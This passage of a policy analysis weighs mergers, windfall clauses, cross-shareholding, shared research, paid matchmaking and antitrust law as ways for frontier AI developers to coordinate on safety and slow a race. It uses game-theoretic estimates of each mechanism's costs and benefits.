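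The merger may look better than it is partly because Gan assumes that each developer has its own compute, which leaves the race when the developer does. In a real merger, the partners would pool their chips. By Gan's formulas, a company with twice the compute that still put 50% of it into research would finish in 14.4 months instead of 18. It would have to cut that share to 25% to keep the old pace. Gan does not solve the race between one large company and one small one, but cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) in which companies put more of a fixed pool of resources into speed when it is split among more of them. Merging could therefore still help when the partners pool their compute.

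The second assumption is that two developers are exactly as dangerous as three moving at the same pace. If each developer's project carries its own fixed hazard, Gan's alternative formula gives a hurdle of 7.5% for two developers, barely below the 8.3% for three. Interpolating between Gan's results suggests that the two developers would put about a third of their compute into research, and that the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 55%. That is close to the 53% in the table, but for a different reason. Removing one project would by itself lower the probability to 60%, and slower research by the other two developers would account for only the last five points.

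A merger has these effects only if it joins two developers in the race. In February 2026, xAI merged with SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies. This left the number of developers unchanged and gave one of them more resources. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) put the value of the combined company at $1.25 trillion.

A merger does surprisingly little to reduce the incentive to skip a small safety measure. The next table shows how much a developer gains, as a share of its stake, by being the only one to skip the measure that takes 2.5% of compute. Both columns use the same contest sensitivity and prize.

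| Believed probability of catastrophe | Three developers | Two developers |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.005% | −0.5% |
| 25% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 0% | 0.77% | 0.70% |

With two companies instead of three, a developer that already fears a catastrophe has a clear reason to keep the safety measure, because it bears half of the added danger instead of a third. A sceptic's temptation to drop the measure hardly changes, and in dollars it grows by about 14%, because each company has a better chance of winning the prize and therefore a larger stake.

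### Giving away the winnings

Developers can reduce the winner's prize without merging. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a company promises to donate much of any extremely large profits it makes from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race.

The winner donates a share *τ* of the prize to good causes. A number *w* measures how much the developers mind this. At *w* = 0 they value the donation as much as the money itself, and at *w* = 1 the donated money is worth nothing to them. Because the donation is worth the same to a developer whether it wins or loses, only the rest of the prize is worth racing for. The enmity *e*, which measures how much a developer minds a rival's victory, therefore falls to

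*e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τw*)

If *e* is 0.5 and *w* is 0.4, donating half the prize lowers the enmity to 0.31. Donating all of it lowers the enmity to zero, so the leader has no reason to cut safety and every developer gets 1 − *w* for certain.

Developers should accept a full donation if 1 − *w* is more than they expect from racing. The table shows the highest *w* at which they would accept when teams know one another's capabilities and full safety sets a team back by half the range of capability.

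| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster without the clause | Expected payoff without the clause | Highest acceptable *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 23% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 42% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 45% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 67% | 0.07 | 0.93 |

The more dangerous the race, the less developers need to value the donation to agree to it. Five bitter rivals would give away all their profits even if they thought the money almost wasted, because they expect so little from racing. Bova and colleagues' clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so no developer risks giving away its profits while the others keep racing.

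Once developers know who is ahead, a smaller donation can be enough. If the leader would otherwise choose a safety level *s*, the smallest share that brings it to full safety is

*τ* = (1 − *s*)/(1 − *ws*)

When *w* is 0.5, a leader that would otherwise have run a 50% risk of disaster needs to pledge two-thirds of the prize, and its expected payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.67. A leader that would otherwise have run a 10% risk needs to pledge only 18% of the prize, but it gains almost nothing.

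Bova and colleagues' formulas imply that, under a full donation, the leader would often want to back out of an early pledge after learning its position, although they conclude that developers rarely would. For the two teams in the table's first row, with *w* at 0.4, the leader gets 0.6 under the clause, so it would rather cancel whenever it could have won with a safety level above 0.6. That requires a lead of more than 0.3 points, which happens 72% of the time. An early clause therefore has to be legally binding, because the eventual leader will probably regret signing it. Even a binding clause may be hard to enforce. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a company with such a large windfall could disrupt legal proceedings against it.

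### Owning shares in one another

Under cross-shareholdings, rivals would share the winnings instead of donating them. Suppose each of three developers owns a share *h* of each of the others. The winner keeps 1 − 2*h* of the prize and each loser receives *h*, so winning brings a developer 1 − 3*h* more than losing. That difference would fall to half the prize if each developer owned a sixth of each rival, and to zero if each owned a third.

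Gan does not model shareholdings but calculates the effect of cutting the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter, which changes the contest in the same way as swapping shares of one-sixth. Research falls from 50% to 8% of compute, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Swapping shares would therefore reduce the danger slightly more than merging two of the three developers. It would also do more to discourage developers from skipping the small safety measure, since a sceptic's reward for doing so would fall from 0.77% to about 0.4%.

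Technology companies already own parts of AI developers. Tech Policy Press argues that merger rules miss many of these deals because they are designed to catch takeovers, not partial stakes and computing agreements. Britain's competition authority, for example, let Amazon's partnership with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI go ahead. But these deals tie developers to their suppliers and do not give OpenAI a share of Anthropic's success. Even if rival developers owned shares in each other, a chief executive whose pay and reputation depend on one company would still want that company to win.

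### Publishing capability findings

In Gan's model, developers could remove both motives for racing by publishing every capability finding immediately. They would all work from the same frontier, so nobody could get ahead and speed would no longer affect who won the prize. Any developer's research would also advance that frontier and raise the hazard they all share, so each developer would weigh the whole danger against its own impatience. The hurdle would fall to 0.25% a month, the same as under a common rule, without anyone having to limit research.

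This would restrain even sceptics. A developer that skipped the 2.5% measure would bring the common arrival date forward by less than three days. At Gan's discount rate, that is worth about 0.02% of its stake, compared with 0.77% in the race.

Gan lists three ways real sharing falls short. A developer that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes. Any research it keeps private gives it a reason to speed up again. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out and which may not accept any restraint. This last problem is the most serious for an American agreement, because its members would be giving away the lead that lets them slow down.

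The companies are moving in the opposite direction. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three rivals were exchanging information to stop others from copying their models' outputs. Sharing *safety* findings is much easier to arrange, but the companies would still compete for the prize.

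### A paid matchmaker

Sharing can also make a race faster. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary scheme that would charge developers for this. An intermediary would find pairs of developers with something to trade, such as computing power, data or discoveries that do not compete directly. It would charge them a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research.

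Kapelko builds on Tan's model, which has a "suicide region" where players deploy AI even though the expected result is negative. As the fund pays for more safety research, deployment becomes less dangerous, until this region disappears.

A deal multiplies the partners' combined value by *k*. It also brings deployment closer, so the fee should equal the extra expected harm:

fee = *D* × *λ*e^(−*λt*) × 2(*k* − 1)/*μ*

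Here *D* is the loss in a catastrophe, *λ* is the speed of safety learning, *t* is the time spent on safety research before deployment, and *μ* is the growth rate of the developers' value. The middle factor is how much each unit of lost time adds to the risk, and the last factor is how much sooner the deal makes deployment happen.

Developers will use the intermediary if the fee is lower than both their gain from the deal and the cost of arranging it themselves. Once introduced, two developers could avoid the fee on later deals by dealing directly. The intermediary would exclude any developer it caught doing this from future deals, which is a strong threat if developers expect many such deals.

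Kapelko expects the gains to exceed any reasonable fee, but they may not exceed a fee that covers the full harm. Take two companies worth $500 billion each and a deal that raises their combined value by 1%, or $10 billion. Suppose *λ* is 0.35 a year, *t* is two years and *μ* is 50% a year. The deal then hastens deployment by about two weeks and adds 0.7 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If *D* is $1 trillion, the fee is $7 billion and the deal goes ahead. If *D* is above about $1.4 trillion, the fee exceeds the gain. This limit is the same for a deal of any size, because the fee and the gain both grow with *k* − 1. A catastrophe that ruined more than a few companies would cost far more than that. A fee that covered the full harm would then stop the deal, which is good, but it would raise no money for the safety research fund.

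Safety research can also make AI more capable. Kapelko proves that if too much of the funded work does this, arranging more deals cannot fix the problem. The intermediary would have to pick projects that improve safety without improving general performance, and researchers often disagree about which those are. The proposal is most useful for pricing cooperation that developers already want. It does not directly make them keep a particular safety measure.

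### When Merck made a rival's vaccine

Companies sometimes stop competing and help a rival. In January 2021 the drug company Merck dropped its two Covid-19 vaccines after disappointing early trials. Five weeks later, Merck (2021) announced that it would help make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine.

Johnson & Johnson needed the help. It had fallen far short of its plan to deliver 12 million doses by the end of February, and it now expected to reach 20 million by the end of March and 100 million by June (American Hospital Association, 2021). Merck agreed to use one American plant to make the vaccine and another to put it into vials. Officials said this could double Johnson & Johnson's output (Fortune, 2021).

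President Biden's administration brokered the deal and paid for much of the preparation. A federal agency offered Merck up to $268.8 million to adapt its plants, starting with $105 million under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry in emergencies. Merck could later use the plants for its own Covid products, as the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *BARDA helps facilitate historic Merck-J&J COVID-19 vaccine collaboration* explains. This made the offer more attractive because Merck had already been planning to invest in vaccine production, according to Scrip's *Merck & Co. Will Manufacture J&J Vaccine, Other COVID-19 Medicines*. The government also told the Defense Department to give Johnson & Johnson daily logistical help.

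The help could not come quickly. Fierce Pharma reported an estimate that the vial-filling plant would take about two months to get running and the other plant several months more. By then the vaccine had other problems. Regulators paused its use for ten days in April over rare blood clots, and in December the government's health advisers recommended the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines instead. Americans received fewer than 20 million doses in total.

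Merck's terms were much better than those of OpenAI's charter because they gave it a named partner, a defined task and a paying customer. But Merck had already lost the race when it agreed to help, so it gave up no chance of winning. OpenAI promised to stop while it might still win, which is a much greater sacrifice. The Merck deal is therefore good evidence that a government can turn a failed competitor into a useful supplier, but weak evidence that a company would abandon a promising project for safety.

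A government could pay an AI developer that drops out of the race to lend its chips and researchers to a careful rival's safety work. Using them for capability research would instead speed up the leader. The US government may find some companies willing to talk. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that Amodei, in a September essay, asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety.

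### Whether a small safety cost can justify so much

The case for these heavy clauses is strongest in nearly tied races. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities range over 100 points, a leader only a tenth of a point ahead of a bitter rival runs a 90% risk of disaster to avoid a safety cost of one point. Under a late windfall clause with *w* at 0.5, a pledge of 95% of the prize would bring the leader to full safety and raise its expected payoff from 0.10 to 0.53. In races with these settings, the gap is small enough to make the leader cut safety only about 2% of the time, so developers could sign a clause limited to near-ties and would probably never have to pay.

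Sharing the profits from winning the race also works when nobody can see what a developer is doing, because those profits would be harder to hide than a switched-off classifier. A single profit-sharing clause would weaken the temptation to skip any safety measure, including those not yet invented, while a rule about classifiers covers only classifiers. In Gan's calibration, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of a full-speed takeoff, so even a clause that took effect late could cover most of it.

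These are good reasons to negotiate a profit-sharing clause before anyone knows who will lead, but much weaker reasons to merge. A merger would have to happen before a near-tie arose, and it is hard to undo. It would also concentrate power over AI in fewer hands, even if the race never became close.

Even profit-sharing is more than developers need when a safety measure delays them by eight or nine days and customers can still switch to a later model. Merging three developers into two would remove only a tenth of what a sceptical developer gains by skipping the measure. A regulator certain to catch the breach could remove the whole gain by halting that developer's research for as long as the measure would have delayed it.

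## Comparing what coordination costs with what it removes

An agreement is worth making only if it costs developers less than the problem it solves, which is the gain a developer gets from being the only one to skip a safety measure. For a measure that takes 2.5% of compute, that gain is 0.77% of the developer's stake, or nearly $4 billion for a company that expects to be worth $500 billion. Skipping a three-month delay gains the same company about 8%, or $40 billion. These figures are for a developer that sees no danger, which is the hardest kind to hold to an agreement.

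### What an agreement costs

If each developer employed twenty negotiators and lawyers and paid for ten resident evaluators, at an assumed $500,000 a year per person, it would spend $22.5 million over an 18-month race, or less than 0.01% of its stake. The shared delay costs more because each developer receives its stake later. The loss is 0.07% of the stake for the smaller measure and 0.75% for the three-month delay.

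Auditors who work at several companies could leak secrets. In Gan's contest between three developers, a rival that saves a month takes about 1.25% of each competitor's stake, so a developer whose secrets saved both rivals a week would lose about 0.6%. If secrets leaked in every direction, the developers' relative positions would stay the same, but all three would arrive sooner. If each saved eight or nine days, that would cancel the delay from the 2.5% measure and any safety benefit of that delay.

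Legal risk is the hardest cost to estimate. Suppose a court found that an agreed three-month delay had made the companies' products 5% less valuable for a year. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year by July, so the harm would be $5 billion, which American antitrust law would triple to $15 billion for private plaintiffs. With a one-in-five chance of losing, the expected cost is $3 billion, or 0.3% of two stakes of $500 billion each. A delay a tenth as long would cost a tenth as much. Company lawyers are more cautious than one would expect from these sums, partly because the Justice Department can prosecute the clearest violations as crimes and send executives to prison.

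An agreement can also create false confidence. Suppose one in five developers has secretly switched off a safeguard, and inspectors catch half of them. One in nine of the developers that pass inspection still lacks the safeguard, and outsiders who treat passing as proof of compliance will stop checking for violations.

| Cost | 2.5% measure | Three-month delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiators and evaluators | Under 0.01% of the stake | Under 0.01% | Assumed staffing |
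| Shared delay | 0.07% | 0.75% | Gan's discount rate |
| Secrets that save both rivals a week | 0.6% | 0.6% | Gan's contest, assumed leak |
| Legal risk | 0.03% | 0.3% | Assumed damages and odds |
| Barriers for smaller firms | $10 million of paperwork is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 20% for one earning $50 million | The same | Assumed bill |
| Concentrated power | Slight | Serious, because rivals decide together when products appear | Judgement |
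| False confidence | Moderate | Larger, because the public relies on the delay | Judgement |

### How American law treats deals between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". A company that slows down by itself, as OpenAI did for two weeks in 2026, does not violate it because it has made no agreement. Courts apply one of two tests to agreements between competitors. They usually treat price-fixing, dividing up customers and limiting output as illegal *per se*, which means they condemn the deal without weighing the reasons for it.

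Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which has three steps. The challenger must first show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or keeping products off the market. The companies must then show a benefit to competition. If they succeed, the challenger can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefit.

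Suppose five developers agree to use the same test for jailbreaks. A challenger would struggle to show harm to competition, since each developer still chooses its own prices and release dates. If they instead agree to hold back new models for three months, the harm is easy to show because customers have to wait. The companies then need to show an offsetting benefit to *competition*, and public safety may not count as one. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defense as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

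That case worries the antitrust researcher Felstead (2026), who asks in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* whether safety could justify a joint pause. He grants that a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who weren't their customers. But a company's chief lawyer has to decide whether that chance is worth years of litigation.

Joint research has better protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and extended in 1993, requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. Partners that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can limit damages to the actual harm instead of three times the harm, and may recover their legal fees if they win. The law covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research findings. It excludes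 agreements that restrict the sale or supply of a product, so it would not protect a joint delay.

The law is more useful for AI safety when cooperation is formal. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, expects it to cover shared benchmarks and joint attacks on models. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) describes it as generally unavailable, because researchers who need to cooperate urgently seldom wait for a contract. Both can be right, since a shared evaluation runs for years under written terms and so fits the law much better than a phone call about a newly discovered jailbreak.

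### From shared tests to an agreed pace

The ranking below is a judgement based mainly on Felstead's analyses.

| What competitors agree | Legal risk | Reason | What would lower the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| To share test methods | Low | It resembles joint research | A contract, notice to the agencies, no talk of prices or release dates |
| To meet common safety standards | Low to moderate | Courts use the rule of reason for standards bodies, but a standard can shut out rivals | Open membership and published criteria |
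| To delay a release | High | It limits output | A short delay that an independent auditor triggers |
| To limit the pace of development | Highest | It limits output with no natural end | A law that requires it |

Testing unreleased models carries more risk than testing public ones because it can reveal a competitor's plans. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025.

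The antitrust risk of a delay depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 that developers pause work on a type of model when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead compares the four versions they described. If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge. If the developers sign a contract with one another, they risk *per se* condemnation. If each signs separately with the same auditor, they have a better case for the rule of reason, although one company's failed test still halts another's work. If a law requires the pause, antitrust is no obstacle.

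OpenAI once promised to stop competing with a rival that was close to building AGI and to assist it instead. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But Felstead points out that assisting the rival would probably need the rival's consent, and the two companies would then have an agreement that kept a product off the market.

The features that make a pause work also make it easier to challenge under antitrust law. Commitments, notices, inspections and penalties prove that an agreement exists and show its terms. Broad membership adds to the legal risk. The agencies' 2000 guidelines offered a "safety zone" to collaborators with no more than 20% of a market, and to joint research that had at least three independent competitors. A pause among the leading developers could never have qualified, because it works only if no comparable developer is left out. The agencies withdrew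 those guidelines in December 2024 and are now revising them, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

Government encouragement alone gives companies little protection from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies would have had no immunity for their scheme to prop up prices even if federal officials had tacitly approved it. The signatories of the White House accord could therefore still be sued over what they agree to at their meetings on standards.

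### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI business) and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They ask for triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement.

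The plaintiffs' evidence is almost all public. They treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer and the other leaders' endorsements that day as acceptance. In the complaint's words, the companies' deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs cite no internal documents and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They also do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" between the most powerful companies.

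No court had publicly ruled on the claim by early December. The claim looks weak on its central point, because supporting a slower pace in general terms is different from agreeing to one. None of the endorsements set a speed or a date, and Anthropic released a new model in November, ten weeks after the one before. Courts have also refused to treat parallel conduct alone as a conspiracy. The plaintiffs' strongest evidence seems to be OpenAI's statement that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. If the case survives the first challenges, the plaintiffs can demand records of those talks.

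Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reported a recent ruling in another AI case. A California judge threw out subscribers' antitrust claim that Microsoft had harmed them by making OpenAI use only its cloud, but refused to send the rest of the dispute to arbitration. That case concerned a supplier and its customer, so it is a poor guide to a claim about four rivals.

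The plaintiffs also use Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was risky. If courts accept that argument, careful companies will have a reason not to ask the government before they cooperate. They might drop the cooperation or go ahead with it in private.

### Who could give permission

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Companies have since approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Another American official wanted to hear more about the proposed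 collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

Most antitrust specialists who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, also opposed an exemption. The Chamber asked them in November whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needed special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). The most common answer was that existing law was adequate but guidance from the agencies would help. One specialist wanted binding regulation instead, and another warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

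Several of the specialists trusted the rule of reason to separate genuine safety work from collusion. That seems right for shared tests and standards but doubtful for an agreed delay, which a court might condemn without applying the rule of reason. Another thought the engineers' case arguably forbids courts to weigh safety against competition at all. The answers therefore support guidance for the lighter kinds of cooperation much more than they support leaving a joint delay to existing law.

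Guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC does not bind subscribers or state attorneys general. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but the reply often takes months and describes only the department's present intentions.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks introduced in July, would go further by exempting two kinds of conduct. Developers could share information and help each other address serious dangers such as biological weapons or loss of control. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first sent the Justice Department written notice of the danger and the planned restriction. They would not have to wait for a reply.

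A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for no other substantial purpose. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the danger overall. These conditions suit a short pause after a failed test better than an open-ended limit on speed, whose effects on profits would be hard to separate from its effects on safety. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

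Legal uncertainty is already discouraging cooperation, according to a Just Security article written by people who advised on the bill. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter foreign companies that train models on the outputs of American ones. He said such copying had helped shrink the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. By avoiding this kind of cooperation, developers may have lost lead time that they could have spent on safety.

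### The seven-day reviews of 2020

The agencies can work faster. In March 2020 the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer requests about Covid-19 projects within seven days of receiving the information they needed. In early April the Justice Department told five medical distributors that it would not challenge their plan to work together to supply protective equipment. In July it gave a similar answer to six drug companies that wanted to share information about factories for antibody treatments.

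A seven-day review would suit a shared evaluation or a common standard for classifiers. If developers had to wait six months for an answer before adopting the 2.5% measure together, they would go without it for a third of an 18-month race. But the 2020 projects were meant to produce more of something scarce, so they are a weak precedent for an agreement to produce less. A favourable letter also would not have stopped a private lawsuit.

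Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the government approve voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it for medical supplies in August 2020. An agreement on AI would need the president's support, and Trump rejected the September calls for regulation.

### Whether safety coordination protects the leaders

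Companies have often used safety rules to keep competitors out, so suspicion of AI developers is reasonable. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that the company was shaping rules to benefit itself at the expense of start-ups. He used the same term for Amodei's plan for legislation in November 2026, according to Axios.

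Opponents of monopoly make a related complaint about private deals. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and argue that companies can hold safety talks without one. Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time.

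Sacks distrusts laws that the leaders help to write, while Hanley and Rao distrust deals that the leaders make among themselves. A public rule addresses Hanley and Rao's complaint but not Sacks's. If lawmakers accepted both complaints in full, developers could do little except restrain themselves individually, which achieves much less than a common rule.

Size exemptions address part of Sacks's complaint. The revenue threshold in California's SB 53 spares most start-ups the law's heaviest duties. But revenue is a crude measure of danger, because a start-up with no products but billions of dollars' worth of chips could train a model as dangerous as the leading firms' models. It would be better to exempt firms whose models are well behind the frontier until they catch up.

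Whether coordination protects the leaders also depends on what they coordinate. A costly audit burdens small firms most, while a delay that binds only the leaders helps their challengers. In Gan's contest, a challenger six months behind three evenly matched leaders has about a 17.5% chance of winning the prize, and a three-month delay for the leaders alone would raise that to 21%. Customers have more reason to complain than challengers do, because the leaders could keep selling their existing models without having to outdo one another.

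Current law also favours large companies, which can pay for the legal advice that cooperation needs. Just Security notes that the Frontier Model Forum includes no start-ups. Clear guidance would help small developers most. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) has asked the agencies for guidance on AI safety cooperation, which suggests that support for such guidance extends beyond the leading developers.

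### The four mechanisms side by side

The tables below show how much of a sceptic's gain each of the four kinds of coordination removes, for three evenly matched developers with stakes of $500 billion.

For a pledge with an exit clause, suppose rivals discover a breach a quarter of the way through the race and then drop the measure too. The company that cheated keeps a quarter of the 0.77% gain. It also avoids three-quarters of the shared delay, which a sceptic counts as a further gain of 0.05%, so its total gain is about 0.25%. For a shared evaluation, suppose inspectors visit monthly, have a 50% chance of catching a breach on each visit, and make the company restore the measure. The cheating then lasts two months on average, and the company gains only 0.09%.

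**The measure that takes 2.5% of compute (gain from skipping it: 0.77%, or $3.9 billion)**

| | Voluntary pledge | Shared evaluation | Compute or capability limit | Merger or shared profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation removed | Two-thirds, or none if nobody notices the breach | About 90% | All, with a large enough penalty | A tenth if two of the three merge, nearly half if each owns a sixth of each rival |
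| Who must join | The leading American developers | The same | The same | Two for a merger, all three for shares |
| Penalty and detection needed | Lost reputation worth $1.2 billion, discovery within 4½ months | A one-day halt to research, monthly visits | A nine-day halt if detection is certain, 17 days if it is 50% likely | A penalty for the remaining 0.4–0.7% |
| Cost of coordinating | The shared delay of 0.07% and little else | The same, plus up to 0.6% if secrets leak | The same as a pledge, plus wrongful halts | Advisers' fees, antitrust review, more concentrated power |
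| Main way it fails | Rivals cannot see the breach | The company hides a system from the inspectors | Measurement is too coarse | The temptation hardly changes |

**A three-month delay (gain from skipping it: about 8%, or $40 billion)**

| | Voluntary pledge | Shared evaluation | Compute or capability limit | Merger or shared profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation removed | Two-thirds, leaving $13 billion | About 90%, leaving $4 billion | All, with a large enough penalty | A tenth for a merger, nearly half for shares |
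| Who must join | Every developer less than three months behind | The same | The same, and Chinese developers too if the delay recurs | Two for a merger, all three for shares |
| Penalty and detection needed | Lost reputation worth $13 billion, discovery within about five months | A nine-day halt, monthly visits | A three-month halt if detection is certain, six months if it is 50% likely | A penalty for the remaining 4–7% |
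| Cost of coordinating | The shared delay of 0.75% and legal risk of 0.3% | The same, plus leaks | 0.75%, with no antitrust risk if a law sets the limit | Advisers' fees, antitrust review, more concentrated power |
| Main way it fails | Breaking the promise pays too well | Inspectors can report a breach but not punish it | The law arrives too late | A large temptation remains |

The penalties in the tables are sized for a sceptic who cares only about money and time. A company whose staff would resign over a broken promise might keep to the smaller measure without a formal penalty. Embarrassment alone seems much less likely to outweigh $13 billion.

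### Where a heavier mechanism costs more than it saves

A developer that puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% gains about 0.4% of its stake, or $2 billion, when all three developers keep the 2.5% measure. It gains roughly 4%, or $20 billion, from the three-month delay if Gan's refitted value of 1.7% a month holds throughout. These sums already allow for the shared delay, so they are the most the developer should be willing to pay to cover all the other costs of coordinating.

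A merger costs far too much to be justified by the smaller measure, the part of a sceptic's gain that it removes. That part is worth only about $350 million to a $500 billion company, while bankers' and lawyers' fees would come to $500 million if they charged 0.1% of the company's price. Any case for a merger has to rest on its effect on the whole race.

Measurement error makes a compute limit a poor tool for the smaller measure. An auditor who can tell capability research from other work only to within five percentage points cannot reliably detect a breach of 2.5 points, and will sometimes accuse a company that has complied. A developer wrongly halted for 17 days loses 1.5% of its stake. If an honest developer has a 20% chance of such a halt during the race, its expected loss is 0.3%, most of the 0.4% it hoped to gain. The same auditor could easily detect a cut from 50% to 8%.

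Shared evaluations place little burden on developers unless secrets leak. A developer that lost a week's secrets to both rivals would give up 0.6% of its stake to secure a gain of 0.4%. Inspectors who check whether a classifier is running don't need access to training methods, which avoids most of this risk, but inspectors who enforce a limit on research must see much more. For a three-month delay, however, the gain is 4%, so even the full 0.6% loss is comparatively small. Evaluators can also check many safety measures in one visit, which spreads the burden of the visit across them.

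For the longer delay, a private agreement could still be worth its legal risk to a developer that fears a catastrophe. A sceptical developer would see only a loss, and could defensibly cite the risk of a lawsuit as its reason to refuse. A law would remove that reason, but passing one takes time. When companies feared that sharing information about cyberattacks might violate antitrust law, the agencies issued reassuring guidance in April 2014, and Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. That is longer than the whole takeoff period in Gan's model, which lasts 18 months.
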